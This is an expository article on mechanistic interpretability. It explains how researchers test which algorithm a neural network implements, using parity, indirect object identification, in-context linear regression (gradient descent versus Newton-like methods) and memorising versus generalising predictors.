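# How researchers identify the computation a neural network performs by comparing it with baselines and alternative models

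## What it means to say that a network carries out a particular algorithm

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training. Its developers choose an architecture and data, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the steps by which the network gets from an input to an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Many algorithms give the same answers, so researchers who propose one as a description of a network need to compare the network with something else, such as a rival algorithm or a second network that lacks the supposed mechanism.

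### Networks, transformers and the tools for looking inside them

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the resulting list. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers the layers compute, called activations, change with every input. Most of the methods described here read or alter activations without changing the weights.

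Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of component that read this vector and add their output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head weighs the tokens in view and brings in a mixture of information from them. Feed-forward layers (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. At any depth, the vector is the token's initial encoding plus everything that earlier components have added, so a researcher can remove a single head's contribution and see what remains. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

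A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry that information, but later layers may not use it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see how much the behaviour degrades. The crude method sets the component's output to zero, but later components may depend on its usual average value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zeroing in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and instead replaced the component's output with its average over a reference set of sentences.

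An intervention is any change a researcher makes to an activation while the network runs, such as ablation. A more informative kind, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input. The network then finishes running with activations from both inputs, and the researcher checks whether the output matches the proposed algorithm's prediction.

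A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. They usually test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the circuit alone still does the task.

### Same function, same states, same causes

"This network carries out algorithm A" can mean three things, each stronger than the last. The functional claim is that the network gives the same output as A on every input. The state claim is that the network also computes the same intermediate values as A. The causal claim is that the network also uses those values to produce its output, so that changing one of them changes the output as it would in A.

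The functional claim, that a network computes the same function as an algorithm, implies very little about mechanism. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks this as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms share any given function over a finite set of inputs. It is also hard to establish. Researchers can compare outputs case by case on a finite set, but no general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function on an infinite set. In practice, researchers test a sample and extrapolate.

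Two systems can match on one measurement and differ on another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact analysis of two noisy systems of four units each. In the first, every unit takes the product of the signs of the other three. In the second, the units form a chain and each copies the one before it. After two updates, the output unit agrees with the input with probability 0.578 in both systems, whatever state the other units started in. After one update, their input-output distributions differ by up to 0.477, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A researcher who measured only after two updates would have no reason to suspect a difference.

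*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three useful conditions for the causal claim. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to do the task, and if the state can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. An intervention can test the other two by setting the state to a wrong value and checking whether the network gives the corresponding wrong answer.

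### An example: parity

Two different procedures can determine whether a string such as 1101 contains an odd number of ones. One, the running flip, keeps a single bit of memory that starts at "even" and switches at each 1. The other counts the ones and checks at the end whether the count is odd.

| Bits read so far | Running flip | Tally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | 1 |
| 11 | even | 2 |
| 110 | even | 2 |
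| 1101 | odd | 3 |

Both procedures answer "odd", and they agree on every other string, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Their intermediate states differ, however. The flip has two possible states regardless of the string's length, while the tally needs a new one for each additional 1.

Now suppose someone stops both after the second bit and changes what is in memory. The flip's memory holds "even" and can only be changed to "odd". The remaining bits, 0 and 1, then bring it to "even", so any change reverses the answer. The tally stands at 2. Changing it by an even number, for example to 0, doesn't affect the answer, because the remaining bits bring it to 1, which is still odd. Changing it to 1 reverses the answer, because it then ends at 2.

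A probe could easily mislead a researcher here. The tally determines the running parity (2 is even), so a flexible enough probe could decode "odd" or "even" from a network that only counts until the last step. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among the field's standard errors reporting that a network computes a concept after finding only that the concept can be decoded from it.

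Interchange interventions also have trouble distinguishing these two procedures. If we copy in the memory from a run that has just read 01, both procedures continue from an odd number and reach the same answer. If we group all the even tallies as "even" and all the odd ones as "odd", the tally responds to every such change just as the flip does. Geiger and colleagues allow an algorithm to ignore distinctions that the underlying system makes, so by their definition a network that tallies as it reads also implements the running flip, at a coarser grain. Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm therefore depends on the alignment map, the rule that matches activations to variables. That rule needs some limit, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that with an unrestricted map a network that solves a task counts as implementing any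 algorithm for it.

The contrast is sharper when the counts are computed in parallel. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, show that a single transformer layer can compute parity this way. Attention adds up the bits before each position, and the feed-forward part takes the remainder on division by 2. Because no count passes from one position to the next, changing the count at the second position does not affect the answer at the fourth, whereas changing a running flip at the second position would reverse that answer. Relabelling the counts as even or odd does not remove this difference. A transformer could also carry out the flip step by step, but it would need a layer for every bit.

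Both occur in trained networks. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and feed their activations back into themselves, on short strings of bits. The trained networks could correctly classify strings of up to 10,000 bits. Van Rossem and Saxe treated each distinct activation vector as a state and drew the transitions between states. In a network with 100 units trained on all strings up to length ten, the states first formed a tree with a separate branch for every string. The network began to generalise to every length once these states had merged into a finite number. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two states led to the same later outputs. A tally could not have ended up like this, because it needs separate states for 0, 2 and 4. The result is evidence for something like the flip, though short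 strings may keep redundant states of their own.

Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers trained on a wide range of step-by-step tasks learned parallel shortcuts that broke down on input lengths absent from training. Which algorithm a network uses matters in practice because two algorithms can perform equally well on familiar inputs but differently on others. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the architecture changed too.

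Even a single architecture can compute the same function in several ways. For the parity of three bits, *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) gives a general construction that takes eight hidden neurons, another that takes six, and a third that sums the bits and needs only four. The trained networks in that study did not learn the four-neuron version, so researchers can't safely assume that training produces the smallest solution.

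### Why a passed test needs a comparison

Suppose a network passes some test for a mechanism. How much this supports the hypothesis depends on how often networks without the mechanism would pass as well. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

P(result | hypothesis) / P(result | rival)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a stated rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis over the rival by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

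The strength of the evidence from a passed test depends heavily on how often networks without the mechanism also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of networks with the mechanism pass, and 85% of networks without it do. The ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so someone who thought it 50% likely that the network had the mechanism should move to about 51%. If only 5% of networks without the mechanism pass, the ratio is 18 and the same person should move to about 95%. The network under study passes in both cases, so readers can't distinguish them from a report that gives only that result.

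The strength of the evidence also depends on the rival explanation being considered. If, hypothetically, 5% of untrained networks and 85% of trained networks that solve the task some other way passed a test, passing would be strong evidence that training had produced some relevant structure, but almost no evidence about which algorithm that structure carries out.

Interpretability researchers have good reason to measure these rates rather than assume them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. It collects reports that probes, sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations down into a few directions from a large dictionary), circuit searches and even causal methods can return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends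 testing every finding against explicit alternatives, and it treats beating a randomised network as a weak test. Passing a stricter test still does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

Researchers compare a network's outputs with those of known algorithms and of simpler rules such as memorisation. They run the same analysis on untrained or randomised networks, on networks trained from a different random initialisation or with a different architecture, and on networks after adding or removing a part that the mechanism needs. They also build simplified models of a network and test their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know.

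### A language task that later experiments share

Parity is a convenient example because each of the two candidate algorithms can be stated in a sentence. The closest thing to a standard example for language models is indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues introduced in a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

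Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. That score compares only the two names, so a third word could still be more probable than either. The right name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent audit of the same model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. When experiments on this task disagree, a useful first check is what each one counted as success.

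The candidate algorithm has three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues matched these steps to groups of attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before, S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. These three groups and four others form a circuit of 26 heads.

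An alternative rule, "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause", always gives the same answer as the three-step algorithm on sentences from the templates. The two give different results if the second "John" is changed to "Anna". No name then occurs twice, so the three-step algorithm leaves three candidates, while the subject rule leaves two. Wang and colleagues used sentences of this kind, with three unrelated names, to compute the averages for their ablations, because such sentences keep the grammar but remove the information about which name is repeated.

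Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated the Name Mover Heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these Backup Name Mover Heads. An experimenter who ablated only the regular heads and measured the drop in performance would therefore underestimate how much those heads contribute when the model is intact.

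## Comparing outputs with known algorithms: regression from examples in the prompt

Algorithms for fitting a linear function to data are easier to tell apart by their outputs than the two parity procedures, which agree on every string. The fitting algorithms predict different numbers when the data are noisy, or when there are too few examples or there is too little time. Linear regression has therefore become a common test case for identifying which known algorithm a transformer carries out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives another reason for using it: statisticians already know the natural answers.

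In-context learning is a network's use of examples in its input to do a new task without any change to its weights. To study it, the experimenter draws a random weight vector w and some random inputs x for each prompt, and computes a label y = w·x for each input. The network reads the pairs (x, y), then a new x, and has to give the matching y. If the prompt pairs (1, 0) with 3 and (0, 1) with −2, then w is (3, −2) and the answer for (2, 1) is 4. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the network can't memorise the answer during training and has to work it out from the examples.

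*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) points out that a network that learns from examples in its prompt resembles any other learning algorithm in its inputs and outputs, since it takes in a dataset and returns predictions. Ordinary least squares does the same, and it is also an in-context learner by the paper's definition.

### The reference algorithms

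Let the inputs be the rows of a matrix X and the labels a vector y. The product S = X'X, where X' is X with its rows and columns exchanged, describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction. Ridge regression finds the weights with a single formula:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹X'y

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, which helps when the labels are noisy. If the weights and the noise are both Gaussian, the right λ gives the Bayesian posterior mean. With λ = 0, the formula becomes ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error on the examples. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and least squares gives the shortest one.

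Gradient descent starts from a guess, usually zero, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

w_next = w − η(Sw − X'y)

The number η is the step size. Iterative Newton instead builds up the inverse of S by repeated multiplication and uses it to compute the weights:

M_next = 2M − MSM, with w = MX'y

For example, if S is just the number 4, its inverse is 0.25. Starting from a guess of 0.2, the rule gives 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.24999936. The number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

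With a suitable step size and starting point, both methods converge to the least-squares answer. Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning it uses only the slope of the error. Newton's method is second-order because it also uses the curvature, which S contains.

### Comparing final predictions

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers on prompts with 20-dimensional inputs and no noise. They compared the predictions with those of three baselines: least squares, the average label of the nearest examples, and an estimate of w made by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results. The trained transformer performed about as well as least squares.

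This result rules out the two cruder baselines, one of which is equivalent to a single step of gradient descent from zero. It is much weaker evidence about the mechanism. Least squares is the best possible method for noise-free problems of this kind, so any network that learns to predict well must produce similar outputs, however it computes them.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) chose problems in which the examples don't fully determine w, so that different valid learning rules give different predictions. They measured agreement by the average squared difference between predictions and by the distance between the weight vectors that the predictions imply. They found these vectors by fitting a linear function to the network's answers on many new inputs.

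The main network had 16 layers and received 40 input-output pairs per prompt. On noise-free problems with eight-dimensional inputs, its predictions agreed closely with least squares and much less with ridge regression, nearest neighbours or one step of gradient descent. The poor fit of a single step does not rule out gradient descent with many steps, which would have converged on least squares and matched just as well.

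Akyürek and colleagues learned more by varying the amount of noise and the depth of the network. The best-matching reference algorithm changed with both, and large networks approached the Bayesian answer. A network that had learned only plain least squares would not have adjusted to noise in this way. But the Bayesian answer is also the optimum, so the match at large sizes has the same weakness as the match Garg and colleagues found.

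Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on the activations. They could decode the weight vector and products such as X'y from late layers, though only with non-linear probes, and they called this evidence preliminary. It is some evidence that the network fits a linear model internally rather than, for instance, comparing the new input with its nearest neighbours. It can't identify the fitting method, because all three reference algorithms use X'y and produce a weight vector.

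### One attention layer and one gradient step

A more specific proposal came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They showed that a single attention layer can take exactly one gradient step. Starting from zero, one step gives w = ηX'y, so the prediction for a new input is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_new)

An attention head computes a sum of this form. It weights each token's contribution by how well a "key" vector computed from that token matches a "query" vector computed from the current token. If the contribution is yᵢ, the key is xᵢ and the query is x_new, the head's output is the prediction above. This construction leaves out the softmax, which a standard transformer uses to turn the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Attention without the softmax is called linear attention.

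The layer can also update the examples by subtracting from each label the part that the step has explained. The next layer can then take another step on what remains.

Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the new input is 3. The sum is 2·1·3 + 4·2·3 = 30, and multiplying it by a step size of 0.2 gives the right answer, 6, in one step. If the prompt instead pairs 1 with 2 twice, the sum is 12 and the same step size gives 2.4 instead of 6. The step size is fixed in the layer's weights, so it can't change from prompt to prompt, and training can only find the value that works best on average.

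Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer, mostly on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions, and compared it with their construction. Over five training runs, the trained layer and one gradient step had the same loss, and the linear functions they produced were almost identical. The losses also matched on inputs of a different scale from those in training. The layer's output depends only on certain products of its weight matrices, and it stays the same if one product grows while the other shrinks to compensate. After correcting for this difference in scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and mixtures of the two sets had the same loss.

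This is much better evidence than a match in predictions, but the architecture allowed few alternatives. One layer of linear attention can only add up products of three numbers from the prompt, such as an example's label, an entry of that example's input and an entry of the new input. A second gradient step needs products of five numbers, so the layer could not have run a longer algorithm. One well-chosen step is a natural way to make the best use of what it can compute.

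The trained networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues attributed this to an extra operation that transforms the inputs as well as the labels to correct for curvature. They conjectured that large language models learn from their prompts in a similar way, though their evidence came from small networks trained on regression.

### Measuring progress from layer to layer

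A deep transformer has enough layers that it could run many steps of an algorithm, and its final output may not reveal which algorithm it ran. If S has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the examples vary widely in one direction and very little in the other. Gradient descent with step size 1, starting from zero, gets the weight for the first direction exactly right in one step. In the second direction, each step removes only 1% of the remaining error, so a fraction 0.99ᵏ is left after k steps, and it takes 459 steps to bring this below 1%.

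Now start Newton with M equal to the identity matrix. The remaining error depends on I − MS, and substituting the update rule gives

I − M_next S = (I − MS)²

Each iteration of Newton's method squares the remaining fraction of the error, so its k-th iterate is exactly the estimate that gradient descent reaches after 2ᵏ steps.

| Newton iterations | Gradient steps to the same estimate | Error left in the slow direction |
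|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 92% |
| 6 | 64 | 53% |
| 8 | 256 | 7.6% |
| 9 | 512 | 0.6% |

Nine Newton iterations make more progress than the 459 gradient steps. Gradient descent also produces every estimate that Newton's method produces here, but after more steps. An observer therefore couldn't tell from a single output which method had run without knowing how many steps it had taken. A series of outputs could be enough, because the equivalent number of gradient steps doubles with each Newton iteration.

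In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to trained networks. They trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on Garg and colleagues' task, using 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples in each prompt. To see how far the calculation had progressed at each layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear output layer on that layer's activations. They then looked for the number of Newton iterations, and separately the number of gradient steps, that gave errors most similar to that layer's.

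Similarity of errors alone barely separates the two candidate algorithms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transformer scored 0.991 with Newton's method and 0.957 with gradient descent. The algorithms differed far more in how many of their steps matched each layer's progress. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations, while the matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps. By the last few layers, the network had nearly reached the least-squares answer, where both methods give the same result and the comparison can no longer tell them apart.

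Fu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with inputs that had variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest. Gradient descent is slow on such uneven inputs, and it needed 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer's performance still matched that of Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had with evenly spread inputs. They drew new directions for every prompt, so the network could not make gradient descent fast by learning one fixed rescaling of the inputs.

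The paper's version of Newton's method starts from a multiple of S rather than from the identity, so the correspondence in the table does not carry over exactly. In the two-direction example, starting from S itself raises the count from 9 iterations to 16, still far below 459.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformer uses some second-order method, but they don't claim it is Newton's method in particular. BFGS, another method that builds up curvature information, also advanced in step with the layers. I − MS therefore need not appear anywhere in the transformer's activations.

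Even this conclusion assumes that layers correspond to steps. The assumption fails for the LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, which Fu and colleagues trained on the same task. Its predictions did not improve from one layer to the next, so there was no rate of progress to measure. Its errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time. The assumption is plausible for the transformer, whose predictions do improve with depth. But the new output layers are probes, so they show only how good a prediction someone could extract from each layer.

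The result doesn't contradict the match that von Oswald and colleagues found in a single layer, because a 12-layer network can run Newton's method and a network with one linear attention layer can't.

### What a proof that a transformer can run an algorithm establishes

Much of this work includes proofs by construction, in which researchers write down weights that make a transformer run a chosen algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues constructed a transformer that performs one gradient step with a constant number of layers and a width proportional to d, the number of input dimensions. Their construction for adding one example to a ridge regression solution has a width proportional to d². Fu and colleagues constructed a transformer that performs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers.

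Such a proof shows that an algorithm is not too complicated for the architecture. It can also provide specific weights to compare with trained ones, as the single-layer construction did, but it gives no reason to think that training finds those weights. Akyürek and colleagues say that their bounds show how much capacity is enough to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Sufficiently large transformers can implement both gradient descent and Newton's method, so a construction for either one doesn't show which of them a trained transformer uses.

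The trained network that Fu and colleagues studied does not follow the Newton construction layer by layer. The construction performs one iteration per layer and would need 29 layers for 21 iterations. The trained network reached a similar result in 12 layers, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three iterations. The proof also uses a different form of attention from the trained network's.

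Proofs about the training objective are more direct evidence of what a trained network does. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) shows that a single layer of linear attention minimises its training loss by implementing one gradient step. If training succeeds completely, the layer should therefore learn this kind of solution, which helps explain why von Oswald and colleagues found it. However, the theorem covers only one layer, and optimisation in deeper networks may stop at other solutions, so researchers have to examine those networks' weights to learn what they do.

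### Reading an update rule out of trained weights

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, did this for networks with several layers of linear attention and no feed-forward layers. Their task was to fill in the missing block D of a matrix:

[ A  C ]
[ B  D ]

Regression is a special case of filling in a missing block of a matrix. The columns of A are the example inputs, B holds their labels, C is the new input and D is the label to predict. Most of the matrices used were 20 by 20, with a missing two-by-two block.

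They simplified each trained network in stages and checked its error as they went. Cutting the number of attention heads from eight per layer to one made little difference. They then grouped weights of similar size and set very small ones to zero. The products of weight matrices that determine a layer's output turned out to be almost diagonal, with only three numbers that varied from layer to layer. Multiplying out a layer with such weights gives an explicit rule:

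A_next = A − ηρAA'A
B_next = B − ηρBA'A
C_next = C − γρAA'C
D_next = D − γρBA'C

Here ρ is 1 divided by the square of A's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which A stretches any vector. In the trained networks, η was about 1 and γ about 1.9. Lutz and colleagues call the rule EAGLE.

The last line is, up to its sign, the single gradient step again, a sum of labels weighted by how well their inputs match the new one. The first line makes later steps more effective by shrinking the directions in which A stretches most, which evens out the inputs. In the two-direction example, A has singular values of 1 and 0.1, a ratio of 10. With η = 1/3, the ratio falls to 6.7 after one layer, 4.5 after two, 2.1 after four and 1.002 after eight, when gradient descent converges at nearly the same rate in both directions.

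Lutz and colleagues tested the extracted rule against the network's activations as well as its outputs. In each of four layers, the average squared difference between the rule's values and the activations was below 0.0006. This supports the state claim, that the network computes the same intermediate values as the algorithm, as does the fact that the rule was derived from the weights. How strongly the figure supports the claim depends on how large the difference would be for a rival rule, such as plain gradient descent. The same rule also appeared, with small modifications, when they limited the width of the attention heads and when they divided the data among several heads that could each see only their own share.

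Researchers disagree about what to call this update. Von Oswald and colleagues, who had found it in the case of a single label, named it GD++, a form of gradient descent with a correction. Lutz and colleagues object that gradient descent searches for a weight vector, whereas the network only transforms data and never receives a weight vector to imitate. They also consider the rule closer to Newton's method, because most of its effect comes from repeatedly evening out A. Both names refer to the same equations, so no experiment on the network could settle which is right. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a 2024 finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and reach second-order speed. For deep networks, the evidence therefore counts against plain gradient descent but is compatible with a corrected version.

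Lutz and colleagues prove that EAGLE converges at a second-order rate, but their proof uses η = 1/3 and γ = 1 rather than the values that training produced. Their networks also lack the softmax and feed-forward layers of the transformer that Fu and colleagues studied. The similar convergence speed suggests that the transformer uses a similar method, but nobody has yet extracted an explicit rule from that larger network.

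### A closed-form solution in some training runs

Gradient descent and iterative Newton approach the least-squares answer by repeated multiplication and addition, which linear attention can do. Computing the answer directly takes division as well. With one input variable and an intercept, a single division is enough:

prediction = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

In this formula, u is the new input, x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the example inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and labels. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, asked whether a small transformer might learn this formula directly. Hagiwara notes that most earlier work had shown what transformers can implement, but not whether training produces it. Zhang and colleagues had analysed training in a simplified transformer and concluded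 that it learns linear functions in context, which more than one procedure could do.

Hagiwara's construction has two layers of linear attention with two heads each. It performs division using layer normalisation, which divides a token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries. The first layer subtracts the averages from the inputs and labels. The second computes C and V and arranges them in the token's vector so that the vector's standard deviation is proportional to V. Normalising the vector then divides C by V. Akyürek and colleagues had used the same method of division in their ridge construction.

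Hagiwara tested whether trained networks do this by training the same small architecture ten times and measuring, across 1,000 new prompts, the correlation between 1/V and the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second normalisation. If a network used the construction, the correlation would be close to 1. It exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs, but was 0.51 in the most accurate run and 0.10 in another accurate one. Hagiwara concluded that the architecture can probably solve the problem another way.

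Hagiwara's follow-up (2026), *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, added a mask that keeps the new input out of the averages, which makes the construction more exact. Again two of the ten runs had correlations above 0.9 (0.97 and 0.99), and this time one of them was also the most accurate run. In that run, the output was almost exactly the sum of the three terms in the least-squares formula, with coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003.

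Those coefficients mainly confirm that training worked, because Hagiwara trained the networks to output the least-squares prediction. The coefficients don't rule out an iterative method. Four steps of gradient descent with the best step size had an average error of 0.000061, compared with 0.000058 for the network. Hagiwara argues that two layers are probably too few for four steps. Hagiwara's earlier construction used three layers for two steps, but that doesn't prove that two layers are too few.

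The trained network also differs internally from the constructed one. In the constructed network, a single activation at the position of the new input contains the whole answer. In the trained network, that activation supplies the slope, while other positions supply most of the average label. Hagiwara attributes this difference to the many ways linear attention can represent the same calculation. Training included a penalty on large output weights, which favours compact solutions like the constructed one.

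The evidence for the closed form is therefore a correlation in a minority of runs and a detailed analysis of one of them. The construction applies equally to all ten runs because they share an architecture. A more direct test would be to change the second normalisation's divisor while the network runs and check whether the predicted slope changes in proportion.

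## Deciding between memorised, rule-of-thumb and general strategies

In the regression experiments, the networks could not memorise answers because every prompt used a new weight vector. If the experimenter instead reuses a fixed set of weight vectors throughout training, a network can do well either by memorising the vectors and recognising which one a prompt uses, or by learning regression in general. On other tasks, a network can also follow a simple rule that is right most of the time. To decide between such strategies, researchers specify several, including crude ones such as always guessing the average, and test which best predicts what the network does.

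### Two ideal predictors

Suppose an experimenter draws D tasks from a wide distribution and trains a transformer only on prompts from those tasks. The memorising predictor assumes that every prompt comes from one of the D tasks. It computes the probability of each task given the examples so far, then averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The generalising predictor does the same over the whole distribution. Both are Bayesian and differ only in their prior, the probabilities they assign to tasks before any examples.

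A small example uses urns of red and blue balls. Say the training set has two urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red, but the experimenter drew them from a distribution in which every proportion was equally likely. The generalising predictor then adds one to the count of each colour and uses the resulting proportion. The two predictors give the following probabilities that the next ball is red:

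| Balls seen so far | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 2 red, 0 blue | 76% | 75% |
| 6 red, 4 blue | 76% | 58% |

The memorising predictor gives the same answer to both prompts because, with these two urns, its answer depends only on the difference between the counts. Testing a network on the first prompt would reveal almost nothing about which predictor it resembles, but the second prompt easily distinguishes the predictors.

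Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, credit Raventós and colleagues (2023) with making this comparison for linear regression, where the generalising predictor is ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on enough tasks behaved like ridge regression. They called the second behaviour non-Bayesian because the memorising predictor is optimal for the training tasks. They also reported that, with many tasks, longer training only brought the network closer to ridge regression.

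Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison on regression, urn and classification tasks, at many points during training. They placed each network on a scale from 0, where its outputs match the generalising predictor, to 1, where they match the memorising one. After the same amount of training, networks with few training tasks were near 1 and networks with many were near 0. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network started near 0 and later moved towards 1, losing its earlier ability to generalise.

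A network that resembled neither predictor would still get a score on this scale, so the score can't show that either one fits well. The paper therefore also gives the absolute distances. It also considers a cruder predictor that always predicts the average, and finds that this predictor stops being competitive very early in training.

### A mixture whose weights change during training

Wurgaft and colleagues then tried to predict the outputs at every stage with a single formula. If M is the memorising predictor's output and G the generalising predictor's, the formula gives the network's output as

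output = pM + (1 − p)G

log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are the predictors' complexities. No program can compute these complexities exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and taking the size of the smallest file. α, β and γ are free parameters.

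The first term is the evidence for memorising, which grows with training because the memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss on the training tasks. The second term is a fixed penalty on memorising, because memorising requires storing every task. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence and p is close to 0. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5, γ(L_G − L_M) is 0.1 and the penalty is 10. The two terms balance when 0.1√N = 10, which is after 10,000 steps. Doubling the penalty moves that point to 40,000 steps. Adding training tasks raises the penalty, so it delays memorisation more than proportionally. It also makes the losses of the two predictors more alike, which delays memorisation further.

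Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three parameters to outputs from 11 training runs and found that the formula also predicted outputs in conditions left out of the fit. They repeated this with networks of different widths, prompts of different lengths and tasks of different dimensions. For regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. The formula also led them to disagree with Raventós and colleagues about the effect of long training. In the urn task, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards the memorising predictor.

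A model with three parameters is unlikely to fit so many conditions by accident. But the weights p and 1 − p sum to one by construction, so a high p means only that the memorising predictor does better than the generalising one, not that it does better than other candidates. The fit also covers only prompts from the training tasks and uses no information about the network's weights or activations. A p of 0.5 could reflect two circuits whose outputs add together, or one procedure whose answers fall between those of the two predictors.

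### Four predictors for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, compared outputs and internal measurements in the same networks. Their prompts came from Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. A table of transition probabilities between ten states defined each chain. They drew K such tables, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state, and compared the transformers' outputs with those of four predictors.

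Given the sequence A B A B A C A, the one-point generalising predictor uses only how often each state has occurred, so it gives A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. The two-point generalising predictor uses what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, A. B followed twice and C once, so it gives B 2/3 and C 1/3. The two memorising predictors instead identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence, one from the frequencies of single states and the other from the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. Both then use that chain's stored table.

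Gibson and colleagues measured how far the network's predictions diverged from each predictor's, averaging equally over sequences from the training chains and from new ones. New chains matter because the memorising predictors have no stored table for them. Almost every network began close to one-point generalising. With few training chains, it then moved to one-point memorising and gradually to two-point memorising. With more than about 94, it switched abruptly to two-point generalising. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, it would eventually have switched again, to memorising. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how long that later switch took with fewer chains.

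The internal measurements are consistent with most of this account. A network that uses pairs has to combine each state with the one before it, and the first layer's attention to the previous state rose sharply when the outputs began to match a two-point predictor. In the two-point generalising phase, the second layer attended to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, a pattern called an induction head. In the two-point memorising phase, the second layer spread its attention over the whole sequence.

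These attention measurements do not separate one-point generalising from one-point memorising, because the first layer attends broadly in both cases. Comparing outputs is also weak evidence at large K, where the network looked similar to both one-point predictors because both give close to uniform predictions. Gibson and colleagues separated the two strategies by tracing circuits, cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the output changed. The current state plays almost no role in the generalising circuit, whereas the memorising circuit combines it with the frequencies to retrieve a stored table.

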